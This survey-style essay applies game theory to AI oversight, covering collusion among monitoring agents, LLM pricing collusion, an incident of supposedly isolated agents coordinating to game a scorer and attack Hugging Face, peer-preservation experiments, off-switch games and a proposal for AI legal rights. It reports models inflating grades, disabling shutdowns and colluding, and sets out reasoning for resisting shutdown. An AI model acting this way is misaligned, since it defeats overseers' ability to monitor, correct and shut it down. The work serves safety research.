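Meeting the condition seems easier than aligning any one system. The researchers wrote 100 variations of a prompt for judging ethical scenarios and compared the resulting scores with those from the original prompt. The best weighted combination had about 52% less error than the best single variation, and more than 70% less when the target was film ratings by real people. In simulated markets of up to six systems, the user's worst equilibrium usually improved as more systems joined. But the theorems assume that the systems reach an equilibrium that may be very hard to compute, that they commit to fixed ways of conversing, and that the user draws the right conclusions from what they say.

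The condition also gives some protection against collusion. When it holds exactly, any deal that hurts the user lowers the weighted sum of the systems' payoffs, so at least one system with a positive weight must lose. In the example, a deal to recommend drug A every time would reduce the two systems' total payoff from 2 to 1, and no payment between them could make both better off. This protection fails when the systems share an interest that the user lacks. If some patients need no drug and both companies profit from any prescription, no weighting cancels the bias, and adding more drug companies would not help.

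### Coalition-proof rules

In an ordinary equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A rule is coalition-proof if, in addition, no group of players can make all its members better off by agreeing on different strategies that no member or smaller group within it would then want to abandon. The definition ignores side deals that their own members would break, because such deals pose no threat.

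Suppose that two agents monitor each other. Breaking a rule is worth 4 to an agent. A true report earns the reporter 1 and costs the offender 6. An agent that expects its partner to report it loses 2 by breaking the rule, so it complies and gets 0. If both have broken the rule, they face these payoffs:

| | Second agent stays silent | Second agent reports |
|---|---|---|
| First agent stays silent | 4, 4 | −2, 5 |
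| First agent reports | 5, −2 | −1, −1 |

Reporting always pays 1 more than silence, so it is dominant. If the agents meet only once, neither can rely on the other's silence, and the rule works. But both would gain by breaking the rule and keeping quiet, which gives them 4 each instead of 0. If they meet again with probability δ, and a report makes both comply from then on, silence pays when

4 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 1/5.

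Raising the penalty doesn't solve this problem, because agents who both stay silent never pay it, so it doesn't enter the condition. Raising the reward for a report to *B* does help, since the threshold becomes *B* / (4 + *B*). But if the penalty is 6 and the reward is above 2, both agents can break the rule, report each other and still make a profit. A reward of 12 raises the threshold to 3/4, but to prevent this the designer then needs a penalty above 16, and the agents must have that much to lose.

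In debate, the two rewards always add up to 1, so the systems cannot both increase their reward by colluding. This makes debate look safer, but the designer controls only those rewards. If both systems also want to avoid retraining, or want people to believe something false, they can still both gain by colluding, whoever wins the debate.

### Similarity, repetition and separation

The agents can settle on silence without communicating. In the example, repeated contact is enough, for the same reason that it sustains cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. When several arrangements are possible, systems trained on the same material are also likely to pick the same one, just as two drivers from the same country keep to the same side of the road.

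Copies of one model may be able to collude without expecting to meet again. If an agent expects its copy to choose as it does, keeping silent is the better choice, because both get 4 if they keep silent and −1 if they report. Drawing monitors at random from a large pool makes repeat encounters less likely, but that doesn't help much if every agent in the pool is a copy of the same model.

Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that designers can choose conditions under which collusion fails. He focuses mainly on very capable systems that answer questions, propose plans and criticise one another's proposals.

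| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| Partial collusion is enough | One defector can ruin it |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims |
| Free communication | Few, narrow channels |
| Repeated decisions with visible actions | Single decisions, mostly hidden from other systems |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge |

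Drexler points out that good engineering often favours the second column anyway. Developers want several independent proposals, critics with different methods, and fixed models that treat each problem afresh. Critics that are copies of one model add less protection because they share weaknesses and so tend to fail together.

Sceptics doubt that such barriers would hold against systems much more capable than their designers. If twenty such systems would all do better by cooperating, a designer who can't see how they would do it has only weak evidence that they can't. This objection is stronger against two debaters who exchange long arguments than against many narrow systems that rarely interact. It also assumes that the systems have goals beyond their current task, which Drexler's design is meant to avoid.

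Separation can also make agents less honest with each other. In a market, repeated contact and public records keep agents honest, but they also help sellers collude against customers. The designer therefore has to decide which agents should be able to cooperate and on what. AISI lists how to define independence for these proposals as an open problem. Pricing experiments show that independence can't simply mean that the systems come from different companies.

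### Prices above the competitive level

Pricing is the best-studied case of collusion between programs. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple algorithms could learn by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. The algorithms answered a price cut with cuts of their own and then returned to the high price. Fish and colleagues later got similar results from language models told only to maximise long-run profit, and the models' written plans included concerns about price wars. Assad and colleagues found that in German towns with two competing petrol stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

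High prices alone don't prove that sellers are colluding. Researchers have traced some high prices to pricing algorithms that tried too few alternatives, though customers pay more whether or not there is collusion.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied how similar the sellers were. Most of the sellers ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Patient sellers had instructions to maximise profit over a long period, while short-sighted sellers mainly pursued immediate profit.

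| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two sellers with unequal access to data | 7% |
| Larger and smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Patient language model and simple learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

These results support several of Drexler's conditions. Different aims, unequal information and a larger number of sellers all weakened collusion, although moving from two sellers to three raised prices. A difference in size between the models had little effect. The smaller model followed the larger one's lead, which seems to have made agreement easier.

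Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested what happens when sellers use models from different companies. Four sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that maximised their joint profit was 2.05. Each seller earned 0.08 per round if all four charged the competitive price and 0.20 if all four charged the higher one, but a seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 could earn 0.34. Lee used each company's cheapest model, with as little reasoning as the settings allowed.

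Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit available from full collusion, and four copies of a small Gemini model captured 72%. DeepSeek's model captured 24%. GPT-5 nano captured none, because its prices drifted so high that customers left. Markets that mixed different models were on average no less collusive than uniform markets, where every seller used the same model. Only the mixed market with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive than the average uniform market. In the Cournot market described earlier, pairs of different models also colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

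The results of Lee's experiment depended on which models took part. Gemini opened with the highest prices, and mixed markets that included it were more collusive than markets made up entirely of any one of the models involved. But Gemini earned less than Claude or DeepSeek when they shared a market, because they priced slightly below it and it rarely responded. An authority that punished only the seller that raised the price would therefore miss the sellers that profited most.

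Buying AI systems from several suppliers is therefore a poor substitute for giving them different aims and information. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) similarly concludes that auditing the prompt and the underlying model is not enough, because how a seller deploys its agent also affects prices. A fixed fine is also an unreliable remedy. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that such fines, unlike damages, do not grow with the overcharge. In Lee's market, a fixed fine of 10 would exceed a seller's gain from full collusion only for the first 83 rounds.

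### Copies that agree and copies that fight

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments with groups of the company's own models. In one, three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same, and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Cutting private communication was therefore not enough to prevent coordination, and prices are hard to hide from sellers because customers need to see them.

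The agents also behaved alike without being asked to. When 30 copies started work on a game at the same moment, 18 gave their first piece of work the same name. But similarity did not always produce cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could communicate, they settled on the same strategy and then all defected at once, which lowered everyone's reward.

Conflicting instructions can also be enough to turn copies of a model into real opponents. Anthropic asked three agents running the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the agents treated the others' interference as deliberate and began to sabotage their work. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to set identical systems against each other.

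The rivalry often didn't last. Runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In several of these, the agents held a contest between the three languages, and the losers gave up what their users had asked for. A truce was better than continued fighting in this case, and some agents also asked for a human to step in. But the same skill is a danger for a designer who relies on conflict, because two monitors that can negotiate an end to a pointless fight can probably also agree to stop watching each other.

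### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in a test of computer security skills. Each was supposed to work alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

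Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so they shared an interest in getting the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. They divided the work, and one agent made roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The attack grew out of this effort and seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was under way soon joined it, though they recognised that it was outside their task.

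Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the others. A payoff table that counted only an agent's own score would not have predicted this, because each agent does better if another takes the risk. They did so partly because organisers looked for agents with little budget left, which had less to lose. But METR also found a general inclination to help peers. If agents value each other's success, a reward for reporting has to outweigh that too, and the designer may not know how large the reward must be.

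The incident is strong evidence that agents separated on paper can't be assumed to stay separate in practice. It is weaker evidence about rival agents, since these agents shared a goal and had no reward for exposing one another. Some of their attempts to cooperate broke down in conflict, and they did not find a general way to fool the scorer in the period under review. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems to read the records, so the details are less certain than the overall picture.

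There were other cases. OpenAI has said that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that AISI saw instances of Mythos 5 coordinate across separate evaluation runs.

### Whether models protect each other

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) also tested whether a model will do its job when honesty would harm another model. One task was to grade another AI system's work, which deserved to fail, when a failing grade meant that the other system would be shut down. Nobody told the model to protect the other system, but it could see a record of how well the two had worked together. All eight models tested sometimes protected the other system, for example by inflating its grade or disabling the shutdown. They did so even for partners they recognised as uncooperative,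 but more often for cooperative ones, at rates of up to 99%.

A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the direction of the effect in five models, though the rates for some differed considerably from those in the original study. When it replaced the AI partner with a human employee who would lose their job, the four models tested protected the human about as much as the AI system. This suggests that they were not favoring AI systems over people. Why a monitor is lenient hardly matters to a designer, because it lets misconduct through either way.

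Keeping a monitor from learning its history with the system it checks should reduce this leniency, though probably not to zero, because models also protected bad partners. Training may reduce it further. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' debate experiment often conceded at first, but rarely did after training with an opposed reward. However, it also learned to find fault with correct work, so somebody would need to check the accusations of a monitor trained this way.

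## When an AI has reason to let itself be switched off

A designer who can't rely on monitors can still switch off a system that misbehaves, if the system allows it. In the peer-preservation experiments, models sometimes disabled another system's shutdown, and an AI system can also have a reason to disable its own. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee once somebody has switched it off, so disabling the switch helps it do its job, even if it has no fear of death. A system with almost any fixed goal has the same reason to disable its switch.

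In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs no penalties. They model an AI that tries to serve a human's preferences, is unsure what those preferences are, and treats the human's use of the switch as evidence about them. Such an AI may have an incentive not to disable the switch.

### Serving preferences the AI does not know

The off-switch game is a small example of what researchers now call an assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced the general version. A human and an AI act in a shared environment, and in each round both receive the same payoff, *R*(*s*, *h*, *a*; *θ*), which depends on the situation *s*, the human's action *h*, the AI's action *a* and the human's preferences *θ*. Only the human knows *θ*. The AI starts with a probability for each possible value of *θ* and revises these probabilities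 as it watches the human.

The AI has to find out what the human wants. Because the two share a payoff, the human gains by teaching and the AI gains by learning, although the rules reward neither directly. Screening deals with the opposite problem, in which the designer has to find out what the AI wants. Since the model assumes a shared payoff, it does not cover an AI whose aims differ from the human's. That case calls for limits on the AI's permissions or a bargain with it.

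### Act, switch off or defer

In the off-switch game, an AI considering an action has three moves. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the AI off.

Suppose the AI thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The human knows which value is correct.

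| AI's move | If the action is worth +10 | If the action is worth −10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is the best move, and it yields 4 more than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human never errs, deferring beats the AI's next-best move by the smaller of two amounts: the average harm that a veto prevents, here 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the average benefit that approval secures, here 0.6 × 10 = 6. Both are positive as long as the AI is not certain whether the action is good or bad, so deferring is best even when the AI is 99% sure that the action is good.

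This works only because the human's choice depends on what the action is worth. If lightning cut the power 40% of the time, whatever the action was worth, waiting would yield 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is less than the 2 from acting. An AI that thought its operator's interruptions were just as random would have a reason to disable the switch.

Now suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability *q*, blocking a good action or allowing a bad one. Deferring then yields

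0.6 × (1 − *q*) × 10 − 0.4 × *q* × 10 = 6 − 10*q*,

which is more than the 2 from acting only when *q* is below 0.4. If the AI thinks that the action is good with some other probability *p*, of at least one half, deferring yields 10(*p* − *q*) and acting yields 10(2*p* − 1). Deferring is better when *q* is below 1 − *p*. With equal stakes, then, the AI should defer when the human is less likely to be wrong than it is.

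An AI that is certain the action is worth +10 gets 10 by acting and 10 − 10*q* by deferring. Deferring to an infallible human therefore gains it nothing, and it does worse if the human can make mistakes.

The off-switch game shows why a fixed goal makes an AI resist shutdown, and how uncertainty about the goal can remove that resistance without making the AI eager to switch itself off. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Soares and colleagues' earlier attempt at corrigibility, in 2015, could at best make an AI indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. But the game assumes several things that are hard to ensure: that the AI aims at the human's good, that it stays uncertain, that the human is competent, and that both can see the same facts.

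### An error in the AI's aim

The game allows the AI to be unsure of the human's preferences but assumes it makes no mistake about how they determine its payoff. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error breaks this assumption. An AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52*θ*, where *θ* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. One AI in ten has a sign error and calculates 2 + 52*θ* instead, so when *θ* is 1 it values the risky action at 54 rather than −50.

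The faulty AI values the risky action at 2 or 54 and shutdown at 0. Whatever it believes about *θ*, it has no reason to obey an order to shut down, and it can explain such an order only as a mistake by the human. The disaster happens in 5% of cases and lowers the human's average utility by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases together can raise it.

Carey then tries several repairs:

- If programmers hard-code obedience to a shutdown order, the human can ask for the safe action and shut down any AI that starts on the risky one. This yields 0.9 on average, but a faulty AI that can avoid the point where the switch works will do so.
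- A large reward for shutting down makes the faulty AI obey, but it also makes the sound ones switch themselves off, so nobody gets any work done.
- A reward that exactly makes up for what the AI loses by shutting down gives a fragile result. The AI leaves the switch alone if bypassing it costs slightly more than nothing, and bypasses it if there is a slight gain, for instance from reusing the switch's parts.

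Carey concludes that designers need a small shutdown module that they can verify separately and that works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong. The theorem can't replace a switch that works regardless of what the AI believes. Even if the fault lies in the programming and not in the theory, programming errors are the main reason people want an off switch.

A correctly built AI also needs to know whose interests it should serve. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) consider an AI that serves several people and maximises the sum of their payoffs. Each person may then have a reason to mislead it about their preferences. This incentive is weaker if people have to show their preferences through choices that affect them, because a misleading choice lowers their own payoff.

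### When the AI has learned enough

The AI defers because the human knows something it does not, so it has less reason to defer as it learns more. In the original game, the human's decision about the switch is the AI's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if there were other sources, an AI might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

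Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. Suppose an AI thinks that people want one of three things and has started to pursue the first. When its programmers rush to switch it off, it learns that the first guess was wrong and considers the other two equally likely. Say that an outcome is worth 1 if the AI pursues the right goal, 0 if it pursues the wrong one, and 0.7 if it shuts down and leaves people to pursue the goal themselves. Guessing between the remaining two yields 0.5 on average, so shutting down is better than guessing. But if the AI can stay on, watch people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal, it can expect nearly 1, so it resists shutdown.

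An AI that stops deferring to people once it is sure of its goal might be harmless if the goal is right. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with an AI that wrongly believes people want a universe full of paperclips in their favourite colour. The AI is uncertain only about the colour, so once it has asked, it has no further reason to defer.

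The blog also published an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is critical of the approach. Russell replied that the paperclip AI must have started by giving zero probability to everything people actually want, a mistake designers can avoid. He also argued that staying on to observe is itself an action, so unless the AI is certain that observing is harmless, it has a reason to ask permission for that too. Its final aim doesn't have to be perfect either, since an AI that secured 99.9% of what people could have had would probably still do far better than people would alone.

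Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen while it is still uncertain. It can also foresee that point and protect itself in advance. He expects every learning rule that anyone can now write down to settle on an aim far from human values.

The disagreement is about whether an AI's starting assumptions can be wrong in a way that no evidence will correct. If the assumptions allow for what people really want and lead the AI to interpret their behaviour correctly, it will learn the right aim, and the switch matters mainly until then. If they don't, the AI will stop deferring while it is still mistaken. Arbital adds that the AI would then resist changes to its learning rule just as an AI with a fixed goal resists changes to the goal. Russell's reply is a good defence of learning human preferences, but it does not show that uncertainty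 protects against learning them wrongly.

An AI can have reason to resist shutdown even when its assumptions are correct, if the game is repeated. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) gives an example in which an AI has 100 rounds and two possible actions. It proposes one, and the human tells it to shut down. The AI correctly infers that this action is bad, but it stays on because the other might be good and there are 99 rounds left. Freedman and Gleave fix this by also letting the human say "wait". An order to shut down then implies that neither action is worth taking, so the AI has no reason to disobey. They also note that the AIs in their examples typically paused or sought more information instead of carrying out the plan the human had rejected, which is a much milder failure than Carey's.

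### Human mistakes and the cost of asking

An AI that serves someone's interests should not always obey them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. They also model an adult who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the AI's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its gain from deferring is

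*σ*² × *S* − |*μ*| × *C*,

where *S* measures how steeply the human's chance of approving rises with the action's value, and *C* is the probability that the human overrules the AI's best guess. Greater uncertainty and a more discerning human favour deferring. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the AI's choice depends on just five statistics.

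Even a very small chance of human error can give an AI reason not to defer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant that may book a hotel for its user. It treats the booking's value to her as equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and deferring to a user who never errs is worth 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability *q*, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41*q*, so the assistant books without asking once *q* exceeds about 1.2%. This threshold is far below the 10% chance that booking without asking is a mistake, because a bad booking does little harm and a good one is worth a lot. Her answer may be misleading because of a noisy microphone, a lie or self-deception.

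Neth's example also shows that deferring differs from learning. An AI that maximises expected payoff never expects to do worse by hearing an answer, as long as asking has no downside, but deferring also requires it to obey the answer. With an error rate of 2%, the assistant would let the user answer but would book the hotel even if she said no.

Neth accepts that it can be rational for an AI to overrule a person who is probably mistaken, but this is reassuring only if the AI's starting beliefs are sensible. The game was attractive because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly, but they now have to specify the AI's beliefs about those preferences correctly.

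The AI must also interpret the human's behaviour. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what the AI can learn from an action depends on how the human would have acted with different preferences. If someone switches a machine off every night to save electricity, the shutdown is not evidence about the quality of the machine's work.

Asking also takes time. In the earlier example, an AI that is 99% sure gains only 0.1 by deferring to a perfect human, so it acts alone if asking would reduce its payoff by more than that. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. People judge small steps more reliably than long plans, so dividing the work reduces their errors but increases the number of requests. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, include a penalty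 for sending messages and humans with limited reasoning ability. They find that the AI still leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences.

Designers can't solve these problems by making the AI as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an AI that was more uncertain than its evidence justified deferred more readily but was less useful. The loss in usefulness was greater when the AI had more actions to choose from.

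### Facts that only one side can see

In the original game, the human knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps a perfectly rational human who shares the AI's payoff. In its main example, an AI has obtained code to delete files on a user's computer. The user knows which operating system version the computer runs, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

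| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from the request. A user with version 1.0 then expects −1 from running it and refuses, while a user with version 2.0 expects 2 and agrees, so the average payoff is 1. The pair does better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user can then infer from a request that the code is modern, so only users with version 2.0 agree. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 1.75. Under the best plan, the AI therefore bypasses the user half the time, even though neither of them is mistaken or disloyal.

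If the AI could tell the user which code it had, the user could decide every case correctly, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the AI can always defer if the human knows, or can be told, everything it has observed. If the AI knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer. The second result is worrying for very capable systems, which may see far more than their operators and could also learn those operators' preferences.

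Partial improvements in the user's knowledge or in communication can make an AI defer less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks when the user knows only the first digit of the version number. When the user knows the full number, the best plan has the AI run one kind of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the user has less control. Adding a single message to a limited vocabulary can likewise turn an AI that always waits into one that hardly ever does.

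In these cases, bypassing the human raises the human's payoff in the game. Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may not capture everything a person cares about, so an AI that maximises it can still act against that person's wishes. They do not know how often such cases arise, and their model covers only a single decision. Even so, giving people better information does not guarantee that an AI will consult them more.

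### Recent tests and alternatives

Until recently, researchers had solved only toy assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help a player build houses in a version of Minecraft, without telling it which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures the player wanted. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the player's actions and the rewards, and searches ahead before choosing its own actions.

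| Simulated player's assistant | Share of house completed | Player's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Standard training method, after tuning | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The standard method did badly because an assistant that doesn't know the goal mostly places the wrong blocks at first, so it learns to do almost nothing. The AssistanceZero assistant significantly reduced the number of actions real players needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. It also accepted correction. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

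This partly answers an objection that Astral Codex Ten attributes to the critics, that nobody knows how to build uncertainty about human goals into systems trained by deep learning. But during training the researchers could score the assistant against each house's actual plan, and most of what people want has no such plan. The experiment also did not test whether the assistant would let a player switch it off.

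Other researchers have changed the game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds moves that let an AI block or cause a shutdown, since a satisfactory system would do neither and would still work well when left on. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI chooses in each situation whether to act or ask. It asks because of rewards it has learned instead of uncertainty about the human's payoff, so it could keep asking after it had learned what people want. But the designer would have to set those rewards correctly, which brings back the knowledge assumption.

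*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which some frontier models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task, as we would expect from Russell's coffee example. The paper also reports tests in which a small model chooses between continuing and stopping, and cautions that choosing to continue does not establish a goal of self-preservation. A model might just have learned to finish what it starts. In that case, making it uncertain about human preferences might not change its behaviour.

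*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses the more radical idea of giving an AI the primary goal of being turned off. Such an AI has no reason to disable its switch, whatever it knows about human preferences. But it might choose a destructive way to shut itself down, or first create other powerful AI systems to make sure it stays off. It would also have a reason to misbehave if that led people to switch it off, so its operators would have to make good work a more reliable route to shutdown than misbehavior.

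## Bargains between humans and AI systems

Assistance games do not cover an AI whose aims conflict with people's. Developers can retrain such a system or take away its opportunities to do harm. A bargain would instead make behaving well the better option for the system by giving it something it wants in return. This can work only on an AI that responds to consequences, and it is still uncertain whether current models do.

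Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They propose these rights to keep humans safe, and their argument does not depend on whether AI systems have feelings.

### Why each side would strike first

The argument has four premises.

1. The AI's goals conflict at least partly with people's.
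2. The AI reasons strategically, so it works out what people are likely to do to it.
3. The AI is moderately powerful. It has some chance of escaping human control, but it could also lose a fight.
4. The law treats the AI as its developer's property, which the developer may delete or retrain at will.

Rights would matter little for an AI system much weaker than people, who could switch it off, or for one much stronger, which would have nothing to fear from them. For systems between these extremes, the developer has a good reason to use its legal power to shut a system down and replace it. For example, a system whose goals overlap with the developer's by 40% is worth much less to the developer than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI has a reason to resist, like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, which can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. The developer gets the benefit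 of the shutdown, but everyone shares the risk that the AI fights back.

Salib and Goldstein model the relationship between humans and AI as a two-player game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. For humans, attacking includes shutdown, retraining and total control. For the AI, it means anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. Each side would try to make its victory permanent, because an opponent that recovers can strike back. The table gives the humans' payoff first.

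| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore the AI | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The numbers reflect the assumptions that the winner takes the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of those resources, that attacking is better than being caught undefended, and that two attacks destroy more than one does. Attacking is then the dominant strategy for both sides, and each ends up with 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would have if neither attacked.

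This result also requires a lone attack to be worth more than peace. Suppose the AI needs people to run its power stations and people need the AI to run their supply chains, so that a lone attacker gets only 2,000. Peace is then an equilibrium, though so is mutual attack. The dependence has to be mutual. If only people depend on the AI, attacking is still the AI's best choice, and people who expect this will attack too. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation better, but they study the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

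### Why threats and protections are not enough

Threatening the AI with punishment does not help. A penalty deters only if it adds to what the AI already expects to lose, and this AI expects to lose everything when people shut it down.

The law could instead protect AI systems from the worst treatment, for example by banning their deletion. People would still make the AI work for them, but on milder terms. In Salib and Goldstein's example, people then get 3,500 and an obedient AI gets 1,500. The AI prefers this to mutual attack, which would give it 1,000, and people prefer it to leaving the AI alone, which would give them 3,000. But people are safe only while they exploit the AI, because if they left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking.

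There may also be no terms that satisfy both sides. In the example, the AI and humans divide 5,000. The AI needs more than 1,000 and humans need more than 3,000. If a lone attack were worth 3,999, the situation would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no division would give both sides enough. The AI also has reason to expect people to go back on any improvement in its treatment, because every improvement requires them to give something up.

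### Peace through trade

Humans and AI systems can't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. In the paper's example of a single sale, each party gets 3 if both perform, but without a contract either could get 5 by cheating. If a court makes the cheating party pay damages, that party gets only 2.

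The rights to own property and to sue make the right to contract worth having. Without property rights, anybody could take what the AI had earned, and without a right to sue, its owner could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted bad terms. Corporations already have all three rights, although they are not people and pursue goals of their own.

Each side gains 3 from a trade and would gain 5,000 from a successful attack, but an attack ends the game, whereas trade can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001. Peace is then an equilibrium. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium too, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack as well. Salib and Goldstein expect both sides to choose peace because they gain so much more from it. They also favor granting AI systems rights early, while people can still force them to work for nothing. Giving up that advantage would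 be a credible sign that people intend to cooperate.

The calculation is too favourable to peace in two ways. It gives an attacker 5,000 in total, however much the attacker has already earned from trade. In practice an attacker would probably keep some of its earlier gains, so what should deter it is the trade still to come. The calculation also ignores the chance that trade will end. Salib and Goldstein suggest that discounting future gains would generally just raise the number of trades required, but it can also make peace impossible. If another trade follows each one with probability δ, the expected total is

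3 / (1 − δ),

which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. If the chance that trade ends is 1 in 1,000 each time, peace is worth only 3,000, however patient the players are. Both sides must always expect at least about 1,667 more trades.

There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between people. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. But the wider record is mixed. In one literature survey that Salib and Goldstein cite, only about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as found the opposite. The evidence also may not apply to AI systems, which might gain power faster than human groups usually do.

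### When one side is getting stronger

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight when a settlement could spare both of them the losses of war. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over, each expects 40% from war. Both would do better with any settlement that gives each more than 40%. Fearon argued that they might still fight because they hide information about their strength, can't divide what they are fighting over, or can't commit to a settlement.

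Commitment is the hardest problem when an AI is growing more powerful. Suppose that humans and an AI will divide a prize of 100 later, and that fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 10. The AI would win a fight with probability 0.2 now and 0.8 later.

- If humans fight now, they expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70.
- If they wait, the AI can expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from a later fight, so it will not settle for less. That leaves humans at most 30.

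Both sides would prefer an agreement that gave humans 75 and the AI 25 to an attack by humans now, which would leave the AI with an expected 10. But humans know that the AI would demand at least 70 once it was stronger, so they attack now. The agreement fails because the AI can't bind itself to accept less than it could later take, even though neither side is mistaken about the other's strength.

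A deal becomes possible when the growth in the AI's expected winnings is no larger than what the two sides together would lose by fighting. In the example, the growth is 60 and the loss is 20. Any one of these changes would be just enough to make humans willing to wait:

| Change | Amount required |
|---|---|
| The AI's power grows less | It wins a later fight with probability 0.4 instead of 0.8 |
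| Fighting costs more | 30 for each side instead of 10 |
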